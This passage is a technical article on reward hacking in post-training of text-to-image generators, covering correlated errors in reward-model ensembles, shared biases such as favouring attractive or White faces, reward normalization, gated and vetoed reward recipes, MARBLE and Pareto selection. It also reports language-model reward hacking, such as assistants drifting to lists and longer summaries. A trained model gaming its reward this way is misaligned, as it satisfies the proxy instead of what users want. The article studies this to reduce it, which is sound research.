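$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Four models with an error correlation of 0.6 have $\text{Var}(\bar e)=0.70\sigma^2$ and count as 1.43 independent ones. Eight count as 1.54. As more models are added, the count approaches 1.67, and 60% of the error variance remains. Lowering the correlation does more than adding models. Two models with a correlation of 0.1 count as 1.82 independent ones, which is more than any number of models with a correlation of 0.6.

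### Picking the best of 100 images

Suppose a developer uses best-of-n selection, generating 100 images for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest mean score across the reward models. Assume that image quality and each model's error are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. The errors are independent of quality, both are independent from image to image, and every pair of models has the same error correlation.

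The largest of 100 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2.51. If the mean error has variance $v$, the mean score has variance $1+v$, so the winning score averages $2.51\sqrt{1+v}$. On average, a fraction $1/(1+v)$ of that score is true quality and the rest is error, so the winning image has an expected true quality of $2.51/\sqrt{1+v}$.

| Scorer | Variance of the mean error | True quality of the chosen image | Error in its score |
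|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Four models, correlation 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.92 | 1.35 |
| Infinitely many, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Four independent models | 0.25 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| Perfect judge | 0 | 2.51 | 0 |

The last column is also the proxy–gold gap, because scores and quality both average zero before selection. Using the four correlated models recovers about 20% of the quality that a single model loses to scoring errors, while using four independent models recovers 64%.

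In the Gaussian example, searching more images always improves the true quality of the chosen image, even though the score exceeds that quality by more. With 10,000 images instead of 100, the four correlated models would choose an image with a true quality of 2.95, and the gap between its score and its true quality would widen to 2.07. In real training, however, Shekhar and Zhang's human preference curve peaked and then fell. Such a fall requires something the example leaves out, such as errors with more extreme outliers than quality has, or errors that grow as training moves the generator away from the images the reward models were trained on.

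### What the scores alone can't reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) presents a more general theory, in which models can differ in how much they err and each model has a fixed offset on each prompt.

Their main theorem covers selection from $K$ candidates by mean score. It assumes sub-Gaussian errors, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian with a stated variance, here $v$ for the mean error. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best candidate in the set, then satisfies

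$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_{\text{best}}-q_{\text{chosen}}\big]\le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The bound on how much the winning score overstates quality is half as large, plus the average offset. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by only 41%. At an error correlation of 0.6, even an infinite ensemble only multiplies the single-model bound by $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$, and searching 2,154 images instead of 100 cancels that reduction.

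The bound is also loose. For four correlated models and 100 images, it allows a loss of 5.08, but the actual loss in the table is 0.58. In Afrin and Shihab's own Gaussian simulations, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the bound.

Their result on disagreement matters more for the methods in the previous section. With no differences in offset, the expected variance of the scores across the ensemble is

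$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

This and $\text{Var}(\bar e)$ add up to exactly $\sigma^2$, so disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging removes. With four models at a correlation of 0.6, disagreement accounts for 30% of the error variance and 70% stays in the mean score. If the correlation rises to 0.9, disagreement drops to 7.5% and the mean score keeps 92.5%. The ensemble would then be less reliable, though a developer might take the converging scores as good news. This is why the variance penalty and GARDO's switch both missed the six-fingered portrait.

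No statistic computed from the ensemble's scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Each score is the image's true quality plus that model's error, so if the true quality were higher by any amount $h(x)$ and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. For example, three models might all give a portrait 0.8 because it is worth 0.8, or because it is worth 0.3 and they all overrate it by 0.5. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings.

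Noise in an anchor's ratings looks like error shared by the reward models, because we estimate each model's error by subtracting the anchor's rating from the model's score. If four models had independent errors of variance one and the anchor had noise of variance one, the models' errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the four would count as only 1.6 independent models. Afrin and Shihab show that a second anchor solves this if the two anchors' noise is independent. Estimating the errors separately against each anchor and taking the covariance between the two sets of estimates removes the noise.

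All their experiments with real models use text. In the most careful one, a small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each school mathematics problem, and five reward models scored them. On the 120 test problems, selecting the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Selecting by the minimum score or with a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8%, and the best single reward model gave 7.5%. None of these rules differed reliably from the mean. Averaging all five beat the typical single model by 2.8 percentage points, and the selected answers' scores were less inflated. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the test had little power to separate the rules.

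In another experiment, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.56. The anchor was also a learned reward model, so its errors may have inflated the measured correlation.

The decomposition, the variance formula and the result about disagreement are algebra, so they and the need for an outside anchor apply to images as well as text. The search bound also applies to best-of-n selection of images if the errors are sub-Gaussian. It doesn't cover a generator trained on the reward, as with GRPO or backpropagation, because the error distribution may change as the generator does. The figure of 1.5 comes from a few text reward models and isn't evidence about image reward models.

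### Evidence from language models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues had already seen the problem in practice in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. At each model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The researchers compared ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles of five that shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning.

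Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. When the largest reward models were used to select the best of many candidate summaries, the selected summaries beat the original system's output 90% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Evaluation with a language model that wasn't trained on those data showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

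Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning, an assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them shorter, with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members disagree near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

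That makes BRAID's design look weak, since its four reward heads share one network, much like the ensembles that shared their pretraining.

Other researchers have since measured how strongly errors correlate among language models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges counted as about two.

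It is less clear whether judges from different developers would do better. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which is a good reason to mix families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern on one dataset, but on another the correlation was slightly lower within families than across them. The ten judges in that paper provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would.

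Nobody seems to have published error correlations for image reward models. A team could easily measure them by collecting ratings of the same images from two separate groups of people, using the groups as the two anchors, and computing the covariances between PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and others. Until someone does, any figure for images is a guess, including the 0.6 in the worked example. For now, there is indirect evidence about why these models should err together, and there are measurements of some particular biases.

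### Why image reward models err together

Many reward models start from the same kind of network. PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP H/14 model, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), and *ReCAST* (2026) lists the same model size for HPSv2. An ensemble that combined these two with CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor would depend entirely on CLIP encoders. ImageReward uses BLIP and HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, which are less closely related to CLIP.

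A weakness in the encoder can survive fine-tuning. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) tested scorers on sets of three images in rising order of quality. Plain CLIP ranked the best image above the middle one 52.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. ImageReward did so 58.0% of the time, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. Preference training had evidently corrected much of CLIP's weakness, but HPSv2 and PickScore each still misranked about a quarter of the pairs. We can't tell from the published accuracies whether they failed on the same pairs.

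The training data overlap as well. ImageReward's annotators ranked images from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts and images from Stable Diffusion users, and HPSv2's dataset also draws on DiffusionDB. Most of the images came from generators that are now old. Shen and colleagues argue that such reward models learned only coarse distinctions and are poorly suited to newer generators.

Ma and colleagues provide some support for this. HPSv2 gave identical average scores to three newer generators (Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev), and PickScore ranked weak generators well but middling ones less well. On their own test set, HPSv3's accuracy was 19.3% above HPSv2's and 17.2% above PickScore's. That comparison favours HPSv3, which was trained on the same dataset, but the two older models fell short by similar amounts.

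A third source of shared error is the people who supply the labels. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that every image was AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank one real photograph above another if they found the face more attractive. They did this even when told to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were told to follow their aesthetic preference.

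The reward models showed the same preference. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face images along 40 attributes, one at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with the score. For attractiveness, the correlation was 0.68 with HPSv2.1, 0.64 with PickScore, 0.52 with HPSv3 and 0.49 with MPS, another preference model. No other attribute had a stronger correlation with any of these four. The correlation with ImageReward was 0.30. Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates for CLIP or the LAION predictor.

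This is the best direct evidence of a shared bias in image reward models, and it suggests that the encoder isn't the cause. HPSv3 has a different base network from HPSv2.1 but still scores attractive faces higher, while plain CLIP doesn't show the pattern. Choosing members with different encoders would therefore not remove this bias. ImageReward is less affected, possibly because its annotators were told to judge fidelity, match to the prompt and harmlessness. The correlations from isolated edits overstate how much attractiveness matters in ordinary use. On generated portraits with varied prompts, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score ranged from 0.09 to 0.35, depending on the generator.

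If the gold reward is what people would choose, scoring attractive faces higher is an error only when the user wants something else. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Average attractiveness, which a separate network rated from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The experiment used a single reward, but an ensemble of HPSv2.1, PickScore and HPSv3 would probably have the same effect, since all three score attractive faces higher.

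Subtracting a multiple of the predicted attractiveness from each score also reduced the bias. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needed a network trained on human labels of attractiveness, which is information the scores themselves don't contain.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that HPS and ImageReward also share a racial bias. Both generally give their highest scores to images of White people, and optimizing images for either model made people of other races look White. HPS uses CLIP and ImageReward uses BLIP, so here too different encoders didn't prevent the bias.

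Reward models also seem to share errors beyond faces. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of images (inpainting), using pairs that HPSv2 had sorted into winners and losers. As they added training data, scores from PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor improved along with HPSv2's, but GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. They suspect that the reward models share biases. GPT-4 is also biased, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

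### Where their biases oppose

Errors can also be negatively correlated, in which case an ensemble does better than it would if they were independent. Two models with an error correlation of −0.2 count as 2.5 independent models, and at −1 their errors cancel completely.

Image reward models are most likely to have opposing errors in colour. Shen and colleagues list a reddish tint as a known bias of HPSv2, a purple tint for PickScore and overexposure for ImageReward. Averaging all three should weaken each effect, because only one of the models favours it. These biases aren't opposites, though, since red and purple still combine into a tint and neither offsets overexposure. CLIPScore's tendency towards underexposed images is a better counterweight to HPSv2.1's oversaturation, but Shen and colleagues consider such pairings a compromise that leaves the biases in place.

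Yuan and colleagues trained the inpainting model BrushNet on pairs chosen by HPSv2 and, separately, on pairs chosen by PickScore. GPT-4 then rated the results for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of colour. Training on HPSv2's pairs gave higher ratings on all three, with 81.3 against 70.6 for colour. With another model, FLUX.1 Fill, the colour ratings were much closer, at 71.0 and 69.8, so the size of the difference depends heavily on the generator.

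Yuan and colleagues trace the difference between HPSv2 and PickScore to their training data. In 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's dataset, GPT-4 rated the winning images 4.1 points higher than the losers for colour and 3.6 points higher for composition. In 1,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's dataset, the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. Yuan and colleagues describe the two models' biases as opposite, but PickScore's data appear close to neutral on these ratings. If PickScore is neutral too, averaging it with HPSv2 would halve the preference for vivid colour but not cancel it.

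Two reward models can have opposite errors on one feature and the same errors on another. For example, each model's error might have variance one, half of it from colour, where the two models' errors are exact opposites, and half from attractive faces, where they are identical. The correlation between the errors is then zero, so the formula treats the pair as two independent models. But averaging their scores removes the colour error and leaves all of the face error. Training on the mean would therefore still make every face more attractive, without rewarding distorted colours. HPSv2.1 and PickScore may be a milder case of this, so a low error correlation between them wouldn't be enough to show that they are safe to combine.

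## Training on a weighted sum of rewards

An ensemble combines several estimates of the same quality. Developers often want something else: images that are attractive, match the prompt and spell words correctly, with a separate reward for each. The usual method is to add the rewards up,

$$R(x)=\sum_{k} w_k R_k(x)$$

and train on the total. The weights $w_k$ look like statements of how much each reward matters, but they only mean that if the rewards vary by similar amounts.

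Suppose one reward has a standard deviation of 0.02 across images and another has a standard deviation of 1.0. If the two are independent, their equal-weight sum has a variance of 0.0004 + 1 = 1.0004, and the first reward supplies only 0.04% of it. Training on this sum is almost the same as training on the second reward alone. GRPO's normalization doesn't help, because it divides the total by a single number, which scales both parts equally. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, also warns about high-variance rewards. Multiplying the first reward by 50 would give both rewards equal influence.

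### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalizing each reward within the group before adding. With $R_{k,i}$ for the score of image $i$ on reward $k$, the advantage becomes

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i}-\text{mean}(R_{k,1},\dots,R_{k,G})}{\text{std}(R_{k,1},\dots,R_{k,G})}$$

A final step normalizes these sums over the whole training batch so that the size of the updates doesn't grow with the number of rewards. In effect, the method divides each weight $w_k$ by the spread of its reward, measured separately for each prompt.

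The change also affects rewards that already share a scale. Take a group of two images and two yes/no checks, one for spelling and one for the number of objects. If one image fails both checks and the other passes only the spelling check, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better image passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. Normalizing the total gives advantages of −1 and 1 in either case. Normalizing each reward gives −1 and 1 when the images differ only in spelling, because the tied object check contributes nothing, but −2 and 2 when they differ in both. An image that is better in two ways now gets a stronger update. (The published figures are 0.71 and 1.41, because Liu and colleagues compute the standard deviation with $n-1$ in place of $n$.)

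They also claim that normalizing each reward separately can recover a training signal from a group whose totals are all equal, such as three images that score (1, 1, 0) on one check and (0, 0, 1) on the other. This is wrong for two equally weighted rewards. If the totals are constant, one reward is a constant minus the other, so their normalized scores are opposites and add to zero. A difference can remain only if the weights are unequal or there are more than two rewards.

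The evidence in *GDPO* comes from language models. In five training runs on calling software tools, normalizing each reward separately gave higher correctness and format scores than normalizing the total. Subtracting the mean from the total without dividing by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two cases above, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but the format reward failed to converge with this method in the tool-calling experiment.

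For image generators, the main benefit is probably the common scale, since differences in spread affect almost every mixture of image rewards. Fewer distinct cases collapse into one, because learned reward models give continuous scores that rarely tie exactly.

### Tiny differences, strong updates

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies very small differences in reward. If four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The generator's update is just as strong in the first case, even though the differences may be noise.

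Learned reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of these scores magnifies any small bias in the reward model, and the closer the scores are, the more it does so. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. In their runs, training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images, and training on UnifiedReward produced unnaturally dark ones.

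Pref-GRPO's remedy is to have a judge compare every pair of images in the group and to reward each image with the share of comparisons it wins. Four images that the judge ranks consistently get 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, so these win rates again become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the judge consistently ranks four nearly identical images, the updates are as strong as before. The method therefore depends on pairwise comparisons being more accurate than small differences in score. This is plausible, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

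A simpler fix is to subtract the group mean and skip the division. He et al. tested this without a KL penalty on the text-reading task. HPSv3 finished at 8.32 instead of 8.11, still far below the untuned generator's 9.70, while the text reward fell from 0.93 to 0.92. On the object-detector task, HPSv3 finished at 6.91 instead of 6.73. The division therefore accounted for about 13% of the lost HPSv3 score on the text-reading task and 6% on the object-detector task. But both runs used only a rule-based reward, and the effect could be larger with learned reward models, whose scores cluster more tightly.

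Normalizing each reward separately within a group can amplify small differences before the rewards are summed. Suppose four pictures of a shop sign have text rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and preference scores of 0.283, 0.282, 0.281 and 0.280. With equal weights, the two sets of advantages cancel, so the correctly spelled sign gets no credit because its preference score is 0.003 lower than the highest.

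Dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the whole batch avoids this. If that standard deviation is 0.02 for the preference score and 0.3 for the text reward, the correctly spelled sign loses 0.075 on preference and gains 1.25 on text. The rewards still have a common scale, but a reward that barely differs between the images for one prompt has little influence on that prompt.

### A recipe with gates and vetoes

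Ban, Hsu and colleagues published a recipe that uses batch-wide spreads of this kind in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026). Most of them work at Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people choose between two images without knowing which models made them.

Their recipe begins with three rewards. The preference reward is either PickScore or a new model trained on about 5 million votes from the leaderboard. For the faithfulness reward, a language model turns each prompt into about 18 yes/no questions on what the image should contain, and a vision-language model answers them during training. The reward is the share answered yes, and a question about an object's colour counts as no if the object is missing. The constraint reward works the same way but checks for things that shouldn't be there, such as scenery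 behind a logo that the user wanted on a plain background.

Each reward is normalized over the batch, and all the weights are one. A language model labels every prompt as strict, neutral or open, and a gate applies the constraint reward only to strict prompts, which make up about 31% of the training set. The prompt "cat in red moccasins" counts as open, so a garden in the background is not penalized. On 400 prompts that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the language model's labels matched theirs 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

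They used this sum to train FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, and audited 205 of the trained model's failures. The model repeatedly added unrequested, garbled text and drifted towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

For the second training stage, they built a detector for each pattern. The text detector looks at one image. The style detector compares the image with the frozen original model's output for the same prompt, since it is hard to say from a single picture whether realism has increased. It runs only when the prompt specifies a style that isn't photographic. If either detector fires, $v=1$, and the normalized preference score $z$ becomes

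$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

If an image has the defect, a preference score of 1.2 drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays the same. An image without the defect gets no bonus, so the generator can't use the detectors to raise its reward above the preference score. When Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' verdicts to the sum as a fourth reward, the win rate against the original model fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena reward and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

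The veto removes only the preference score, so an image with garbled text and a faithfulness score of 1.0 still has a combined reward of 1.0. That may be above the average for its group, in which case training would make the image more likely.

In the last step, Ban and colleagues merge the models from the two stages. Each stage trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, while the original weights stayed frozen, and the merge averages the two sets of changes. The table shows how often a vision-language judge preferred each model's images to those from the original model.

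| Training | Arena reward, Gemini 3.5 Flash | PickScore, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| First stage (adds the gated constraint) | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Second stage (adds the vetoes) | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
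| Merged model | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

Combining different kinds of reward clearly beats training on preference alone. The gate also helps, since applying the constraint to every prompt lowered the first stage's Gemini win rate to 60.5% with the Arena reward and 52.0% with PickScore. The advantage over training on preference and faithfulness is less certain, because the paper's text gives it as 7.1 and 4.9 points under Gemini, but the published win rates differ by only 5.3 and 0.4 points.

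The vetoes changed which prompts the model lost on without raising its overall win rate. The first-stage model clearly lost on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the second-stage model on 234, with only 92 in common. This small overlap probably explains why merging helped. Merging two checkpoints from the second stage gave only 64.4% and 56.1% under Gemini.

These win rates are somewhat optimistic, because Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts and trained with a single random seed. Human votes on the leaderboard are better evidence. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after the first stage and to 1,202 after merging, with margins of error of about 13 points. On the usual Elo scale, that 69-point gain means winning about 60% of the time against the original model. Voters therefore preferred the trained model, although the last 12 points are within the margin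 of error. With a stronger generator, Ideogram 4, the first stage gained about 20 points. This time the sum included a reward for rendering text, because training without it had damaged that ability.

The audit added information to training that the reward models lacked, which is needed to correct an error they share. It probably missed some exploits, though. The 205 failures seem likely to be images that lost to the original under the Gemini judge, and if so, they would not include exploits that also work on Gemini.

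### Balancing gradients with MARBLE

Gates and vetoes need someone to decide when each reward applies. In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to set the balance automatically. They argue that most images carry information about only some of the rewards, so adding all the rewards into a single total dilutes that information. For example, a picture of a cat has nothing to do with spelling, and an image with perfect lettering may be ordinary in every other way.

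MARBLE computes a separate advantage for each reward and, from it, a separate gradient $g_k$, the change to the generator's weights that would improve that reward. It scales every gradient to length one, giving $\hat g_k$, and looks for the weights that make their average as short as possible:

$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_k \alpha_k\hat g_k\Big\|^2,\qquad \alpha_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

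Suppose the gradients for PickScore and HPSv2 point the same way and the gradient for spelling is at 150 degrees to them. The plain sum of the three has a cosine of 0.92 with the preference gradients and −0.59 with the spelling gradient, so an update along it makes spelling worse. MARBLE gives half the weight to spelling and half to the preference pair together. The result has a cosine of 0.26 with all three, so a small enough step improves every reward. This weighting also prevents two rewards with identical gradients from being counted twice.

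Weighted averaging cancels only the parts on which the rewards conflict, so it doesn't remove errors they share. If every $\hat g_k$ has a component of 0.3 in the direction of more attractive faces, so does every weighted average of them.

Computing five gradients at every step is slow, so MARBLE solves for the weights once every ten steps, smooths them over time and applies them to the separately normalized advantages. In the other nine steps, it uses a weighted sum with weights it has already computed. This method runs at 97% of the speed of an ordinary weighted sum, compared with 56% when solving for the weights at every step.

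Zhao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, CLIPScore, HPSv2, an object-detector reward and a text reward. The table's starting point is the untuned model with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. In the staged run, they trained on the rewards in a hand-designed sequence.

| Training | Objects | Text | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic (held out) | ImageReward (held out) |
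|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 6.15 | 1.16 |
| Staged | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 1.49 |
| MARBLE with equal, fixed weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 6.55 | 1.45 |
| MARBLE, new weights for each update | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 | 5.89 | 1.17 |
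| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 | 6.59 | 1.53 |

Training on the weighted sum lowered PickScore and CLIPScore, although both were in the sum. Doubling the weights of the object and text rewards lowered PickScore further, to 21.06. MARBLE improved all five training rewards, though it barely improved CLIPScore.

The reason for MARBLE's success is less clear than the paper suggests. Fixed, equal weights on separately normalized advantages already gave most of the improvement in HPSv2.1, PickScore and the held-out metrics. Balancing the weights mainly helped with objects and text, and it often raised the object reward's weight from the equal share of 0.2 to about 0.3. Solving for the weights at every step follows the theory most closely, but it did only about as well as the ordinary weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the weights from one batch to the next.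 Smoothing and reusing the weights therefore seems to matter at least as much as avoiding conflict between rewards.

The direct evidence of conflict is also thin, because it comes from only five mini-batches. The weighted sum worked against at least one reward in four of them, which the paper reports as 80%. MARBLE had no such conflicts in the same five, as its formula guarantees.

In a small blind study, 20 people rated 30 images per method from 1 to 5. For image quality, MARBLE averaged 4.41, staged training 3.58 and the weighted sum 2.79. The study did not include the untuned model, so we can't tell whether training on the weighted sum made the images worse. Across the rated images, the correlation with human ratings of quality was 0.66 for HPSv2.1, 0.17 for PickScore and zero for CLIPScore, which suggests that some of the rewards in the sum contributed very little.

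### Mixing outside training

A weighted sum fixes the balance between rewards before training starts, so changing the balance requires retraining. An alternative is to train a separate model on each reward and average their weights afterwards. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) did this with two LoRA adapters, trained on PickScore and HPSv2 respectively, and showed the images that different proportions produced. Combining the two models' predictions during generation would also have worked, but the compute per image would have grown with the number of models.

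Rewarded soups, another method from 2023, mixes any number of models in this way. If $\theta_k$ are the weights of the model trained on reward $k$, the mixed model has weights $\sum_k w_k\theta_k$. With three rewards, the developer trains three models and can then try any number of mixtures without more training. The mixed model only approximates one trained on the weighted sum of rewards, because a neural network's output isn't linear in its weights. The October recipe instead merges two models trained on the same preference reward, to combine their strengths.

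Another option is to skip training and apply the rewards while the generator makes an image. At each denoising step, *Sample Reward Soups* (2026), by Yao, Pan and colleagues, tries 30 small random changes, scores the results and moves the image towards the changes that scored well. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so the method even works with a reward for how well an image file compresses.

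Guiding images with a weighted sum of rewards requires many scores. Suppose a user wants to see 11 different balances between two rewards. With 30 trials at each of 50 steps, guiding every image separately takes 30,000 scores per prompt. But all the images start from the same noise and remain similar for the first steps, so Yao and colleagues compute one direction per reward and mix those directions in the proportions each image needs. If the images share these directions for the first 20 steps and are guided separately afterwards, the total falls to 19,200 scores. In their experiments, the method matched ordinary weighted-sum guidance with 1.8 to 2.7 times fewer scores.

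With Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance also gave better compromises between rewards than averaging the weights of separately trained models. Yao and colleagues measured this with the same rewards they used for guidance, so the comparison doesn't show that guidance has a smaller proxy–gold gap. They report that the fine-tuned models' images became less diverse, with similar backgrounds for different prompts. This is a reason to expect less reward hacking from guidance, but it isn't a measurement of hacking.

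*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) also lets the user choose the balance between rewards at generation time, and one of its algorithms does so without extra computation.

All of these methods make the weights easier to change, which is an advantage over a fixed sum. A user can lower the weight of a reward that makes images garish, but only if they notice the problem and know which reward caused it.

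### Paying for losses with one large gain

Even when the rewards are perfectly scaled, a weighted sum lets a gain on one offset losses on others. Suppose one image scores +3 on preference, −1 on spelling and −1 on faithfulness, all in standard deviations, while another scores +0.3 on each. With equal weights, the totals are 1.0 and 0.9, so training favours the first image even though it is worse on spelling and faithfulness.

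Halving the weight on preference reverses the order, with totals of −0.5 and 0.75, but a preference score of +6 would restore the original order. A developer can't choose a safe weight without knowing how far training can push the exploitable reward, and learned reward models usually have no fixed maximum. Rule-based rewards, such as a spelling check, are safer in this respect because the score stops rising once the spelling is correct.

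Normalizing rewards within a group of 24 images prevents any image's reward from being more than $\sqrt{23}\approx4.8$ standard deviations above the mean. This limit applies to each update separately. At the next step, the new images have a new mean, and the generator can again trade slightly worse spelling for a slightly higher preference score.

The weighted sum in Zhao and colleagues' experiment led to a similar trade-off, with large gains on objects and text but losses on PickScore and CLIPScore. Ban and colleagues' results are more worrying, and suggest that adding rewards does not in itself keep training from making a model worse. Their baseline was FLUX.2-dev trained in stages on sums of PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with the object and text rewards added in one stage each. The Gemini judge preferred this baseline to the original model only 29.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4 preferred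 it 39.6% of the time. Training on PickScore alone did better, with 46.1% and 51.7%.

One way to prevent such trades is to make a reward conditional. Liu and colleagues found that raising the weight of a difficult objective often failed, because their language models kept improving the easier one. It worked better to count the easy reward only when the difficult one passed a threshold:

$$R_{\text{easy}}'=\begin{cases}R_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } R_{\text{hard}}\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

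For a shop sign, the preference score would count only if the text reward reached, say, 0.9. The preference score of a beautiful sign with a misspelled name would then be ignored. The October recipe's veto follows the same principle, but is triggered by a detected defect instead of a score below a threshold. Pareto selection avoids having to decide how much of one reward is worth giving up for another. None of these rules can protect a quality that no reward measures, so if no reward checks hands, the generator is not penalized for drawing a sixth finger.

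## Selecting images by Pareto dominance or by vote

Pareto selection compares images one reward at a time, so it doesn't require deciding how many points on one reward are worth a point on another. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images in a batch that no other image dominates form its Pareto front. Pareto selection doesn't rank the images on the front, because any two of them either tie on every reward or each score higher than the other on at least one. A majority vote between two images doesn't require converting points between rewards either, because each reward model counts as one vote for the image it scores higher, and the image with more votes wins.

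### Sorting five images by hand

Suppose a generator makes five pictures of a shop sign, and two rewards score them for preference and for correct text.

| Image | Preference | Text | Total | Dominated by | Dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | none | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | none | 5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

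Image 2 scores higher than Image 4 on both rewards, and Images 2, 3 and 4 all score higher than Image 5 on both. No other image is dominated, so the Pareto front consists of Images 1, 2 and 3. Rescaling either reward would not change these comparisons, so Pareto selection avoids the scale problem of weighted sums.

Some methods also use the lower front, which contains the images that dominate no other image. Here, these are Images 1 and 5. Image 1 is on both fronts because it has the best preference score and the worst text score.

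Image 1 is also the kind of image that reward hacking produces. No other image has a preference score of at least 0.9, so Image 1 would stay on the front even if its text score fell to zero. In any batch, however many rewards are used, the image with the highest score on one reward is never dominated, even if it scores last on every other reward. With an equal-weight sum, the bad text lowers Image 1's total to 1.1, which ties it with Image 4, whereas sorting keeps Image 1 and discards Image 4.

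Pareto sorting ignores how much higher one image scores than another. If Image 1's preference score were 90 instead of 0.9, that score would outweigh the other rewards in a weighted sum, but the image's place on the Pareto front would be the same.

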